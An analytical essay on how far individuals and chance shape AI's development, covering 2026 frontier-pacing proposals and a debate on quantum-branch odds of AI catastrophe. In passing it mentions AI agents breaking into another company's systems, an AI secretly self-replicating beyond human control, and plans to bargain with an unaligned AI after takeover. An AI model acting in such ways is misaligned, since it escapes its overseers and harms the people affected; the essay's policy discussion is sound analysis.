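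Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and he distrusted the new system. He was right. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as rocket exhaust.

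Petrov, who is popularly credited with preventing a nuclear war alone, couldn't launch anything himself. His report went to commanders who could also consult ground radars, which would have shown no missiles. Russia said in 2006 that nobody would have launched on data from a single system, though a government has reason to describe its nuclear weapons as well controlled. Specialists in Soviet nuclear forces such as Pavel Podvig also stress these checks. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, was less confident that Soviet leaders would have waited, with a few minutes to decide in a very tense year.

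Petrov believed another officer in his place would have acted differently. He told the BBC in 2013 that he had a civilian education, while his colleagues were professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders. If there was a 50% chance that another officer would have reported the alarm as a real attack, and a 2% chance that such a report would have led to war, Petrov's presence lowered the risk of war by one percentage point. These numbers are guesses, but a one-point reduction would be a very large effect for one officer to have in a single shift.

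Vasily Arkhipov's story has changed more under scrutiny. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice charges to make the Soviet submarine B-59 surface. They didn't know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the usual version, the captain and the political officer voted to fire, the rules required three votes, and Arkhipov refused.

There may never have been a vote. The story comes mainly from Vadim Orlov, an officer on board. He recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that both Arkhipov and the political officer calmed him down. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine on the mission, doubted Orlov's account. Arkhipov himself said the danger came after B-59 had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low overhead and fired warning shots. In *Nuclear Folly* (2021), the historian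 Serhii Plokhy writes that Savitsky took this for an attack and ordered a dive, but a man carrying a searchlight got stuck in the hatch. During the delay, Arkhipov noticed that the Americans were signaling an apology.

If Plokhy is right, both Arkhipov's decision and the searchlight mattered. American ships pursued two other submarines from the same mission until they surfaced. Each carried a nuclear torpedo, and neither fired it, even without Arkhipov on board. So most officers in Arkhipov's place would probably have held back, although those two captains may have faced less provocation than Savitsky.

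In both cases, the next actor would have come too late. Nobody could have called back a nuclear torpedo after its launch, whereas someone could still have invented the transformer in 2019 if it hadn't been invented in 2017.

### Would AI have come later without DeepMind and OpenAI?

OpenAI might not exist if DeepMind had never been founded, and Anthropic would not exist in anything like its present form without OpenAI. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when few respected researchers would admit to working on artificial general intelligence. Google bought it in 2014. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others started OpenAI in 2015, partly because they feared Google's lead, and Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021.

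David Manheim, who works on AI risk and policy, wrote a fictional history in which nobody worried about advanced AI early on and none of these companies existed. Researchers still invent the transformer because they need better translation. Cloud companies quietly sell language models as ordinary business software, and nobody tries to make them much larger for years. But computing power gets cheaper in the meantime, so companies catch up quickly once they notice that larger models work better. By 2027, AI is nearly as advanced as in forecasts for the real world, but it has far fewer safeguards.

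Manheim says this is a story, not evidence. The damping it describes is plausible, because hardware that improves while it is underused allows faster progress later. But demand from companies that had seen what ChatGPT could do drove much of the recent growth in AI chips, and without it there would have been fewer chips available for catching up later. Manheim partly gets around this by having ASML license its machines' technology to other companies during the pandemic, which is an additional and rather lucky event.

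There is some evidence that others could have replaced OpenAI. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported regular relationships between scale and performance in 2017, more than two years before OpenAI published its better-known scaling laws. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, by 2021, but was reluctant to release it. Other companies therefore had the ideas, but the willingness to spend heavily on them and release the result to the public seems to have been rarer.

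The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic probably brought the date of advanced AI forward by a year or two, though nobody can measure this. Its effect on the form AI has taken is clearer, since both companies are now leading developers. It also affected the consequences so far, by making the danger of advanced AI a normal subject for companies that build it. Whether this has reduced the danger is much harder to say, because the same founders also sped up the race.

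### Five days at OpenAI

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors, including its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Three votes would not have been a majority, so any one of the four could have prevented the dismissal.

Within three days, Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman and any employees who followed him, and more than 700 of roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, had signed a letter threatening to leave. By the night of November 21, OpenAI had agreed to take Altman back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him soon left the board.

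The effect of Altman's firing was damped about as fast as it could be, at least on the question of who ran OpenAI. The staff wanted him back, and Microsoft's offer to hire them made their threat to leave believable. If the board had refused, much of the same team would probably have built similar models at Microsoft a few months later. The directors also reportedly approached Anthropic about a merger. If Anthropic had accepted, there would have been one fewer frontier developer, and the merged company might have had a very different chief executive.

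The episode hardly changed when later models arrived, but it did change how the company was governed. It replaced most of the board and showed that employees and investors could reverse the board's most important decision. The consequences are still unknown, because a board's power to overrule its chief executive may not matter for years and then matter enormously if the company has to decide whether to switch off a dangerous system.

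### A president who kept changing position

US President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" on September 14, 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the US far behind China. But on November 19 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

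His government's actions didn't closely match his words. In the same month as the "hoax" remark, the White House took steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised. According to a statement by Altman that Mowshowitz quotes, American developers also agreed under a White House accord to establish safety standards.

Many other presidents would probably have backed the hotline and the standards, since OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July and both countries had reasons to worry. Trump's refusal of strong regulation seems to owe more to him personally, but his party and much of the industry also favored it. Jones and Olken's result for democracies is a reason to be cautious about giving any president credit or blame. But a president can change export rules or the enforcement of competition law without a new act of Congress,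 and such a decision affects every American developer at once.

So far the shifts have not visibly changed the date or form of AI. They may affect its consequences mainly through the companies' own plans for slowing down, because several of those plans need the government's help.

### What Amodei and Pachocki propose

The first of these plans appeared in September in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The essay gives two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly speeding up AI research, and the July break-in showed how a swarm of agents could get out of control. Amodei wants companies to give safety work time to catch up without halting training, and thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

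The essay calls for every frontier developer to give outside evaluators the sort of access that employees have, and commits Anthropic to doing so unilaterally. It then proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government support because competitors face legal obstacles to coordinating in this way. Finally, it proposes that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

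OpenAI has proposed that AI developers agree on "common limits" for training, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they have reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. The milestone might be a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) reproduces the central passage of the proposal. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's pretraining losses on November 22 partly to provide a measure for these limits. He wants other developers to share their losses too, and accepts that the figures help OpenAI's competitors.

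Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. At its recent rate of progress, OpenAI would reach that range two and a half to four months after its current unreleased model. At its average rate since GPT-4o, it would take about seven to eleven months. At either rate, developers would have to agree on a first limit soon for it to have any effect in that range.

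Eight days after Pachocki's post, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for an American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and general pacing of the frontier. The speed limit would be a waiting period, at first perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.

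Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version on its own as an experiment. It also moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The delay let Anthropic move staff to security work, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems.

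The proposals need very different numbers of parties to agree:

| Proposal | Who must agree |
| --- | --- |
| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | Anthropic and the evaluators |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Anthropic |
| A 60-to-90-day wait for everyone | The US government, for American companies |
| Common limits on pretraining loss | In practice, every developer close to the limit |
| A worldwide slowdown | The United States, China and probably several other governments |

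The replacement test also applies to a group of companies. If all the American developers agree to slow down, their replacement is the best developer outside the agreement. Suppose that developer is nine months behind, works independently and keeps its speed. The agreement can then delay the frontier by at most nine months, however strict it is. Every additional member lengthens the possible delay, but is also another company that could refuse or cheat.

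### Would a limit on pretraining work?

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed OpenAI's data on December 4 and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but he thinks a limit based on loss has serious drawbacks. Anthropic's main concern is reinforcement learning. Kaplan argues that a cap on pretraining could push developers toward smaller base models with more of it, which may be less safe (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

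A cap at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 but allowed its more capable o3, which owed its gains to reinforcement learning. If a limit covers only pretraining or only reinforcement learning, companies have a reason to put their money into the other. Kaplan would add a score for the finished model's abilities, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic also worries that developers could spend the waiting time finding better training methods.

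Comparing companies is also difficult. Manheim notes that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well and each have a total loss of 1,000 on it. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.77 and 0.63. A rule against going below 0.70 would stop only the second model, although it predicts no better than the first. An auditor could correct this by measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts. Manheim's complaint is mostly that OpenAI left others to explain why its measure needed adjusting.

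A company could also cheat by raising its model's measured loss while keeping the model capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a capable model that assigns zero probability to any token containing the letter Z, which makes its loss infinite. More subtly, a model could give one token in every thousand a probability of e⁻⁵⁰. This would raise its average loss by about 0.05 and hide almost four months of progress at OpenAI's recent rate. Auditors would probably notice crude tricks, but some changes in training might raise the loss for reasons that are hard to judge.

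The objection to a pause most relevant to damping is that researchers keep making discoveries during it. Larsen and colleagues call this unused progress an overhang. Suppose a pause lasts a year and algorithmic efficiency triples in that time. When the pause ends, a company can apply all those improvements in its next training run, and may soon be close to where it would have been without the pause. Somebody could also steal the improvements and use them elsewhere.

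Larsen and colleagues still favor the limit as part of a larger set of rules. They argue that even a temporary delay gives people more time before the most dangerous capabilities arrive, and that an overhang does no harm if governments lift the limit slowly. They add that Pachocki doesn't specify who would judge compliance.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies record how they use their chips and cut the share that goes to capabilities research, for example from 66% to 20%. If a company's total computing power grew by 2.5× a year, research would regain its previous computing power in about 16 months. Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep errors to about 6%, even when companies try to cheat.

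### Is fourteen days enough?

The mathematician Olle Häggström is unimpressed by Anthropic's 14-day waiting period. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he generously assumes that six more generations of models remain before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, in which case the waits would add up to 84 days.

Even that is too generous, because work continues during the wait with the previous model. If the new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one does, a wait of *w* days costs

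w(1 − 1/s)

days. With s = 1.25, a 14-day wait delays the next model by only 2.8 days, and a 90-day wait by 18.

But the waiting period has a larger effect if AI research becomes extremely fast. However quickly a model could design its successor, Anthropic's current 14-day wait allows at most 26 rounds of self-improvement a year, which would barely restrain a runaway process. A wait of 60 to 90 days would be a real limit, because it allows only four to six rounds. Amodei says that Anthropic may lengthen its wait.

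Some critics object to who is making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for a slowdown, and asks whether the industry should police itself at all. A joint limit could protect whoever is ahead. That is a good reason to have someone else set and enforce the limit, but it isn't an argument against slowing down.

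### Should one company stop alone?

Amodei calls stopping AI altogether infeasible and undesirable. Häggström and others think a company that may be about to destroy the world should stop even if its competitors continue. They call this SURA, for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness". A post against SURA by the writer Scott Alexander started a long argument in the fall of 2026.

In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Alexander says that the best option is a pause by everyone, including governments, and the second best is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. The dispute is about what to do if both fail. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander would then have the more careful companies build powerful AI first, make it safer, and release it only when rivals are about to catch up.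 Buterin objects that this amounts to the same race as before, run by people who are sure that they are the good ones.

Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, defends the race with something like the first row of the table at the start of this section. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and nobody would have a large enough lead to afford expensive precautions. (Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says it had no influence on his views.)

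That reasoning assumes a permanent pause that nobody copies. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a conditional pause, in which a company stops work on capabilities, moves its staff to safety and products, and starts again if nobody joins. If the leader has a six-month advantage and stops for three months, it resumes with a three-month lead, and the frontier is delayed by only three months. But if the second company responds by stopping too, the delay is a year, as shown in the last row of the table.

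A company can also influence others without stopping. When new employees say they chose Anthropic for some responsible practice, Amodei tells them to mention this to the companies they turned down, and he writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, one company partly shapes the form AI takes at several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic, by being ahead, also encourages others to race toward superintelligence, and that even its best practices are far from good enough.

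### Can people steer AI but not stop it?

People who believe AI was inevitable can accept nearly everything in this section. On their view, individuals decide who owns AI, how carefully to test it and what to use it for, but not whether it exists. Amodei holds a version of this position. He thinks AI's risks depend heavily on the people who build and govern it, and he rejects the idea that building it is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster.

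The reply is probably right over several decades. None of the decisions at DeepMind, OpenAI or the White House looks capable of permanently preventing AI, and people would still know how to build it and want it even after a worldwide slowdown.

But how AI is used can depend on when it arrives. A company that waits six months before training a model changes the date only slightly, but it may change the consequences greatly if a safeguard is developed in that time. The reply also assumes that society survives long enough to build AI. If the false alarm of 1983 had led to a nuclear war, the chip factories, the data and most of the researchers of the 2020s might not have existed, and no other group would have been ready to build AI instead.

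## Is the outcome of AI nearly fixed across quantum branches?

A 50% credence in an AI catastrophe doesn't mean that a catastrophe happens in half of the branches that follow from today, because credence reflects ignorance as well as quantum chance.

*Ontological uncertainty and diversifying our quantum portfolio* illustrates the difference with a thought experiment. Ten identical universes each contain a copy of the same person, tied to a track as a trolley approaches. Button A stops the trolley either in all ten universes or in none, and each copy has a 10% credence that it works. Button B uses a quantum random number generator and is certain to stop the trolley in exactly one universe. Each copy has a 10% credence in surviving whichever button it presses, but only button B guarantees that one of the ten survives.

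### Splitting a credence into chance and ignorance

Let q be the quantum chance that AI turns out well, given the exact state of the world today. Nobody knows q, but a person can have beliefs about it, and their credence in a good outcome, p, is the average of the values they consider possible. Let Y be 1 if the outcome is good and 0 if it is bad. Then

Var(Y) = E[q(1−q)] + Var(q),

where E is an average over the person's beliefs about q. The first term is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if somebody told the person what q was, so it measures chance. The second term measures their ignorance of q. The first equals p − E[q²] and the second equals E[q²] − p², so the total is always p(1−p). The credence therefore fixes the total but not how it divides. (Machine-learning researchers use the same formula to separate randomness in an outcome from a model's lack of knowledge, for example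 in *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) and *Uncertainty Quantification in Pairwise Difference Learning for Classification* (2026).)

Here are four sets of beliefs that all give a credence of 50%:

| Beliefs about q | Chance, E[q(1−q)] | Ignorance, Var(q) | Total | How often two random branches end differently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 50% |
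| Equally likely to be 0 or 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 18% |
| Equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.167 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 33% |

In the third row, q(1−q) is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 in both cases, and each value of q is 0.4 from the average, so the variance is 0.4² = 0.16. The last column is twice the chance term. If we pick two of today's future branches at random, in proportion to their weight, this is the probability that AI turns out well in one and badly in the other.

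People who think the outcome is nearly fixed across branches believe the second row is close to the truth. If they are right, the unknown facts affect all the branches in the same way.

"Half the branches" has to mean half the weight, because branches have no definite number. The philosopher David Wallace explains in *Decoherence and Ontology* (2011) that the number depends on how finely we divide space and time, and no division is the natural one. The branches where it is sunny tomorrow can still have a definite combined weight, such as 0.7.

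### From air molecules to AI laboratories

Collisions between molecules amplify quantum effects very quickly. Albrecht and Phillips, in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012), treat molecules as billiard balls and calculate that each collision multiplies the uncertainty about a ball's path by 1 + 2l/r, where r is the ball's radius and l is the distance it travels between collisions. If l is ten times r, each collision multiplies the uncertainty by 21, and ten collisions multiply it by about 17 trillion. They argue that this amplification is enough to account for all everyday randomness, and trace the result of a coin toss to the jostling of molecules in the nervous system.

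*Superdeterminism Without Conspiracy* (2023) calculates that the gravity of a butterfly flapping its wings in the Andromeda galaxy is enough to make the direction of an air molecule on Earth completely uncertain after about 30 collisions, which take a few billionths of a second. Large-scale weather patterns become uncertain within a couple of weeks.

So branches that separate today will have different weather by the end of the month, but they won't necessarily have different AI. Chance events change AI by affecting people, for example by making someone ill or causing two researchers to meet, and this may take months or years to affect anything important. Chance also affects which sperm meets which egg and how the parents' DNA recombines, so different children are born in different branches. However, a child conceived today won't be doing AI research for at least twenty years.

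### Time left and distance from the threshold

How close q is to 0 or 1 depends on how much time there is for chance to have an effect and how large a change is needed. Suppose AI turns out well only if some margin, such as how much earlier a safeguard arrives than the danger it protects against, is above zero at a critical time. Suppose also that the margin would end up below zero without any further effect of chance. We can measure how far below zero it would be in units of the typical shift that one year of quantum chance produces.

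If the yearly shifts are independent and permanent, T years of chance shift the margin by about √T units. Then q is the probability that a shift drawn from a bell curve with this standard deviation is larger than the shortfall. The last column assumes that 20% of each shift disappears every year (a = 0.8 in the earlier model of damping).

| Shortfall | 3 months left | 1 year left | 4 years left | 16 years left | 16 years left, with damping |
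| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 unit | 2.3% | 16% | 31% | 40% | 27% |
| 3 units | 1 in a billion | 0.13% | 6.7% | 23% | 3.6% |
| 10 units | less than 1 in 10⁸⁸ | 8 in 10²⁴ | 3 in 10 million | 0.6% | 1 in a billion |

If the margin would instead end up above zero, the same figures give the quantum chance of a *bad* outcome.

Without damping, q approaches 50% as the time left increases, even with a large shortfall. With damping, q levels off because old shifts fade as fast as new ones arrive. The outcome can therefore be nearly fixed decades in advance only if chance is weak compared with the shortfall and something keeps the effects of chance from accumulating. Nobody has measured the unit in this table, so we can't use it to determine which cell we are in.

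Whether the outcome is nearly fixed also depends on when we ask. Today's q is the weighted average of q across the branches at any later date. If q is 0.5 now, then in ten years it might be 0.99 in half the branches by weight and 0.01 in the other half. People in any of those branches could correctly say that the outcome was nearly fixed, even though it was far from fixed ten years earlier.

A *point of no return* is a time after which almost no small difference could change the outcome. It could come at different dates in different branches, and people might pass it without noticing. For example, if an AI has secretly copied itself to thousands of computers and people can no longer stop it, q may be close to zero even though daily life looks the same as before.

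### A dispute about surviving branches

In 2024, Nate Soares, David Matolcsi and Ryan Greenblatt argued on LessWrong about how close q is to zero if humanity is going to fail. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Greenblatt is a researcher at Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

The dispute began with a plan for surviving an AI takeover. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that people in branches where AI turns out well should later simulate worlds in which an AI takes over, and give ten real planets to every simulated AI that spares its humans. A real AI that has just taken over couldn't rule out being in such a simulation, so it might leave people alive on Earth in the hope of a reward.

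In effect, survivors in good branches would give up resources to save people in bad ones. How much they can offer depends on the weight of their branches. Matolcsi's post quotes an objection from earlier comments by Soares, who thought the outcome was "grossly overdetermined". In his rough calculation, if success requires 75 even-odds quantum coincidences, the surviving branches have a weight of 2⁻⁷⁵, or about 3 in 10²³. The survivors would struggle to secure a single star for the others, even if they gave up everything they had.

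Soares used 2⁻⁷⁵ as a threshold in an argument about trade, not as an estimate of humanity's chances. It is the branch weight at which everything in the survivors' universe is worth about one star to an AI that values all matter equally. Soares confirmed this when Matolcsi asked what the number meant. In a later comment, he added that if a group of people comes nowhere near making AI safe, the branches in which those same people survive probably have a weight far below 2⁻⁷⁵.

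Soares also gave an example that matches the second row of the first table. Suppose a person can't tell whether the facts of computer science allow a civilization to bumble its way to safe AI or make the problem far too hard for it. The person's credence might be 50%, but q would be near 1 in the first case and near 0 in the second. For the second case, Soares asked how far back in time someone would have to go before changing the results of only 75 quantum coin tosses could produce a civilization capable of solving the problem.

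Matolcsi understood the difference between credence and quantum chance but found such a low q hard to believe over five years, because events that don't depend on how hard it is to make AI safe might change the outcome. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip development. Or the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for designer babies and legalize the experiments, and the experiments might work.

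It is easy to underestimate how small 2⁻⁷⁵ is. If eleven independent surprises, each with a quantum chance of 1%, would together be enough to save humanity, q would be at least 10⁻²², almost four times as large. In a bell curve, 2⁻⁷⁵ corresponds to a result almost ten standard deviations from the average. But bell curves are unreliable so far out, because they leave out rare events with large effects. If there is even a one-in-a-billion quantum chance of a war that stops chip production in time, q can't be anywhere near 2⁻⁷⁵, whatever the last row of the second table suggests. (This assumes that the delay would be used well. A war might only postpone the same failure.)

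### What a week of extra work implies

Matolcsi then made a more general argument. Quantum chance affects who is born, who falls ill and whose career ends in a scandal, so it changes how much work people do on AI safety. If all this variation can hardly change the chance of survival, safety work can't change it much either, and Soares would do better to spend his time preventing malaria.

Greenblatt put numbers on a narrower version:

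1. Suppose the risk of an AI takeover would be higher by 1 in 10 billion if Soares had never existed. Greenblatt thought it would be somewhat surprising if Soares believed his effect was much smaller.
2. Quantum chance helped determine whether Soares would be born, about 35 years earlier. (Greenblatt was guessing his age.)
3. Chance could also have produced other people who were as useful. A single bit of randomness at the right time can therefore change the risk by at least about 1 in 10 billion.
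4. Seventy-five bits should be able to change it by more than that, and 1 in 10 billion is already about 4 trillion times as large as 2⁻⁷⁵.

The example of births doesn't work if only ten years are left, so Greenblatt used illness instead. In his example, ten bits of randomness determine whether Soares gets sick or works an extra week. One week is about a thousandth of a twenty-year career, so working it reduces the risk by about 1 in 10 trillion.

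The argument works because a probability can't be negative. If the extra week raises the chance of survival by 1 in 10 trillion, that chance must be at least 1 in 10 trillion in the branches where Soares works the extra week. Ten bits give those branches a weight of about 1 in 1,000, so they contribute at least 1 in 10¹⁶ to q, which is several million times 2⁻⁷⁵.

This is a good argument, and the starting figure is, if anything, low. With 8 billion people alive, lowering the risk of everyone's death by 1 in 10 billion saves 0.8 lives on average. Someone who spends a career on AI safety to protect people alive today presumably hopes to do much better than that. Those who also count future generations can justify the work with a smaller effect, so the argument gives a weaker limit for them.

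### The average case and the typical case

Greenblatt saw a problem with his own argument and called it "a bit messy". Soares's work might be very useful or useless, depending on facts that nobody knows yet. The 1 in 10 billion figure averages over these possibilities, while q depends on which of them is true.

For example, suppose we have a 1 in 1,000 credence that the outcome is close enough for one person to matter. Suppose also that Soares's work improves the chance of survival by 1 in 10 million if the outcome is that close, and makes no difference otherwise. The average effect is then 1 in 10 billion, but the argument puts a lower limit on q only if the outcome is close. If it isn't, which has a credence of 999 in 1,000, q could be smaller than 2⁻⁷⁵.

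Greenblatt's argument therefore refutes the claim that q is tiny whatever the facts are, provided Soares's work has some value. It doesn't refute the claim Soares mostly defended, which is that if humanity fails, q was probably tiny. He agreed that q, measured from today, is well above 2⁻⁷⁵ in some of the worlds he considered plausible, and said those are the worlds where his choices matter.

Both sides can be right. Suppose someone is 45% confident that q is almost 1, 45% confident that it is almost 0, and 10% confident that it is 0.5. They should then give a good outcome a 50% chance. The 50% chance of failure is made up of 45% from the case where q is almost 0 and 5% from the case where it is 0.5. If AI turns out badly, they should therefore be 90% confident that there was never a real chance of success. Yet the expected weight of the surviving branches is still about 5% (10% × 0.5), nearly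 all of it from the possibility that q was 0.5.

Whether the payment plan could work thus depends partly on what the AI knows. If it can't tell a close call from a hopeless case, the 5% average applies, and the survivors may have plenty to offer. If it can tell that the case was hopeless, it has little reason to expect payment from nearby branches. Greenblatt accepted that even a weight of 1 in 10 billion would leave the survivors in a poor bargaining position.

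Soares also thought it much more plausible that 75 quantum coin tosses couldn't save humanity over a few years than over a few decades. He said 75 would very likely be enough with fifty years to go, because chance could produce different people. Once people can hear an AI's self-replicating factories approaching, 75 very likely wouldn't be enough. For a doomed world in 2024, his best guess was more than 75, but he said he hadn't thought about it in detail and expected arguments could change his mind.

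That leaves little dispute about physics. Everyone in the discussion accepted that chance has more influence the earlier it acts. They still disagreed about where the points of no return are, and no one had evidence about that.

### How much larger is ignorance than chance?

In another LessWrong discussion, *A person does not need to understand quantum physics*, a commenter wrote that our uncertainty about the outcome comes more from uncertainty about how AI works than from quantum chance. This is very plausible, because researchers disagree about whether current methods can make a highly capable AI safe, and the answer is probably much the same in every branch.

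The earlier threshold model shows how much this matters. Suppose a person's beliefs about where the margin would end up without further chance follow a bell curve centered on zero, so that their credence in a good outcome is 50%. If the standard deviation of these beliefs is k times that of the shifts chance will produce, two random branches end differently this often:

| k, the size of ignorance relative to chance | Two random branches end differently |
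| --- | --- |
| 1 | 33% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.45% |

With k = 10, ignorance dominates, and the outcome is nearly fixed in the ordinary sense. But the disagreement between branches falls only as 1/k, so bringing it down to around 2⁻⁷⁵ would require ignorance to be roughly 10²² times as large as chance. This is because someone who doesn't know the margin has to give some credence to its being very close to zero, where chance matters a lot. The figures would be lower if close calls were unusually rare, for example because AI is either easy or impossible to control, with little in between.

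The same discussion shows why it means little to say that humanity survives in *some* branches. One commenter was tempted to think that AI research would probably kill everyone in every future branch. The commenter who stressed ignorance replied that this was almost certainly false and gave an example of an extremely rare event that still happens in some branches. Suppose a cosmic ray flips a given bit in a computer with probability 10⁻¹², and a well-protected calculation fails only if 200 bits flip at once, so it fails with probability 10⁻²⁴⁰⁰. If the world's computers did 10²² such calculations a second, people would expect one failure every 10²³⁷⁰ years.

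Branches like that are no reason for comfort, because, as the first commenter pointed out, we are far more likely to be wrong about quantum physics than to end up in one. The second commenter agreed that the weight of the surviving branches was an open question. They might be as ordinary as a change in the weather or as improbable as the cosmic rays.

### Does effort make sense if the outcome is determined?

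Matolcsi asked why Soares worked on AI safety if physics had probably settled the outcome. Soares asked in reply whether people in a fully deterministic universe, who didn't know if they would survive, would give up just because the answer was already determined.

They shouldn't, because their effort helps determine the answer. An engineer may check a bridge so reliably that it stands in all but a millionth of the branches, while without those checks it might collapse in half of them. The bridge's survival is nearly fixed across branches because of the engineer's work, so the work wasn't pointless. Ben Pace, another participant, made the related point that people's uncertainty about the future and the ratio between quantum branches can both be written as probabilities, but have different implications for what people should do.

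Matolcsi's objection is stronger than this reply suggests, because he wasn't arguing for fatalism. Losing a week to the flu has much the same effect on research as deciding to take a week off. If chance often causes people to lose a week to the flu, but this hardly ever changes the outcome, then deciding to take a week off hardly ever changes it either. So for anything that one person might do more or less of by accident, a little more effort makes almost no difference if q is extremely close to 0 or 1.

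It doesn't follow for changes that chance almost never produces. Suppose AI would turn out well if a thousand researchers independently decided to refuse dangerous work, and chance gives each of them a 1% probability of doing so. The probability that all of them refuse is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰. Yet a good argument or an agreement between companies might persuade all of them. One participant, mattmacdermott, compared this to voting. A single vote almost never decides an election, but many people who think alike can decide it together. (If one speech could persuade all thousand, however, the quantum chance of that speech would put a much higher lower limit on q.)

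Nobody knows q, so the value of effort is an average over its possible values. With the earlier 10% credence in a close call, a project that would improve the odds by one percentage point in a close call and do nothing otherwise improves them by 0.1 percentage points on average. That figure is the same whether the uncertainty about the result comes from quantum chance or from ignorance. On these terms, Soares can reasonably think that most possible worlds are already settled and still work for the ones that aren't.

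### Splitting the timeline on purpose

If uncertainty about the outcome of AI comes more from ignorance than from chance, people could deliberately increase the role of chance. In *Splitting the timeline as an extinction risk intervention* (2022), posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and his blog, Measure is unceasing, the forecaster Nuño Sempere proposed using quantum random numbers to make important decisions, so that different branches try different things and don't all fail together.

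Sempere didn't think the butterfly effect had much influence on human extinction, so making a trivial decision at random, such as the color of a house, would leave every branch in the same danger. He suggested randomizing larger decisions, such as whether a major charitable funder should invest in OpenAI. He also suggested making quantum random numbers widely available, for instance to websites and cryptocurrency contracts, in the hope that many people's choices would come to depend on them. As a small precedent, a summer program called ESPR used quantum random numbers in about 2019 to decide whether to admit some of its students.

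If each of two branches independently has a 50% chance of extinction, the probability that at least one survives is 75%, compared with 50% if they share the same fate. With ten independent branches, it is 99.9%. But as Sempere made clear, this independence doesn't make the people in any given branch safer.

Suppose one of two policies leads to safety and the other to catastrophe, and no one has any idea which is which. If everybody simply picks a policy, q is 0 or 1 with equal credence, as in the second row of the first table. If a quantum coin picks, q is certainly 0.5, as in the first row. In terms of the variance formula, the proposal replaces uncertainty about q with chance, while the credence in safety stays at 50%. The coin guarantees that humanity survives somewhere, which matters to people who especially care about that. But it also guarantees a catastrophe somewhere, and people who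 care about the total weight of good outcomes gain nothing.

Using the coin also lowers people's credence in survival whenever they know something about which policy is safe. If they have a 60% credence that the first policy is the safe one, choosing it gives them a 60% credence in survival, and using the coin reduces that to 50%.

Sempere later added a note that he was "no longer as excited" about the idea and quoted two comments that had changed his mind. According to one, there are already so many branches that the exercise is astronomically unlikely to make the difference between one survivor and none. This objection is decisive against the goal of saving at least one branch, since any q above zero already achieves it. It applies only partly to a more modest goal, such as the survival of at least 40% of the branches by weight. In the example with two policies, the coin raises the credence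 in that outcome from 50% to 100%.

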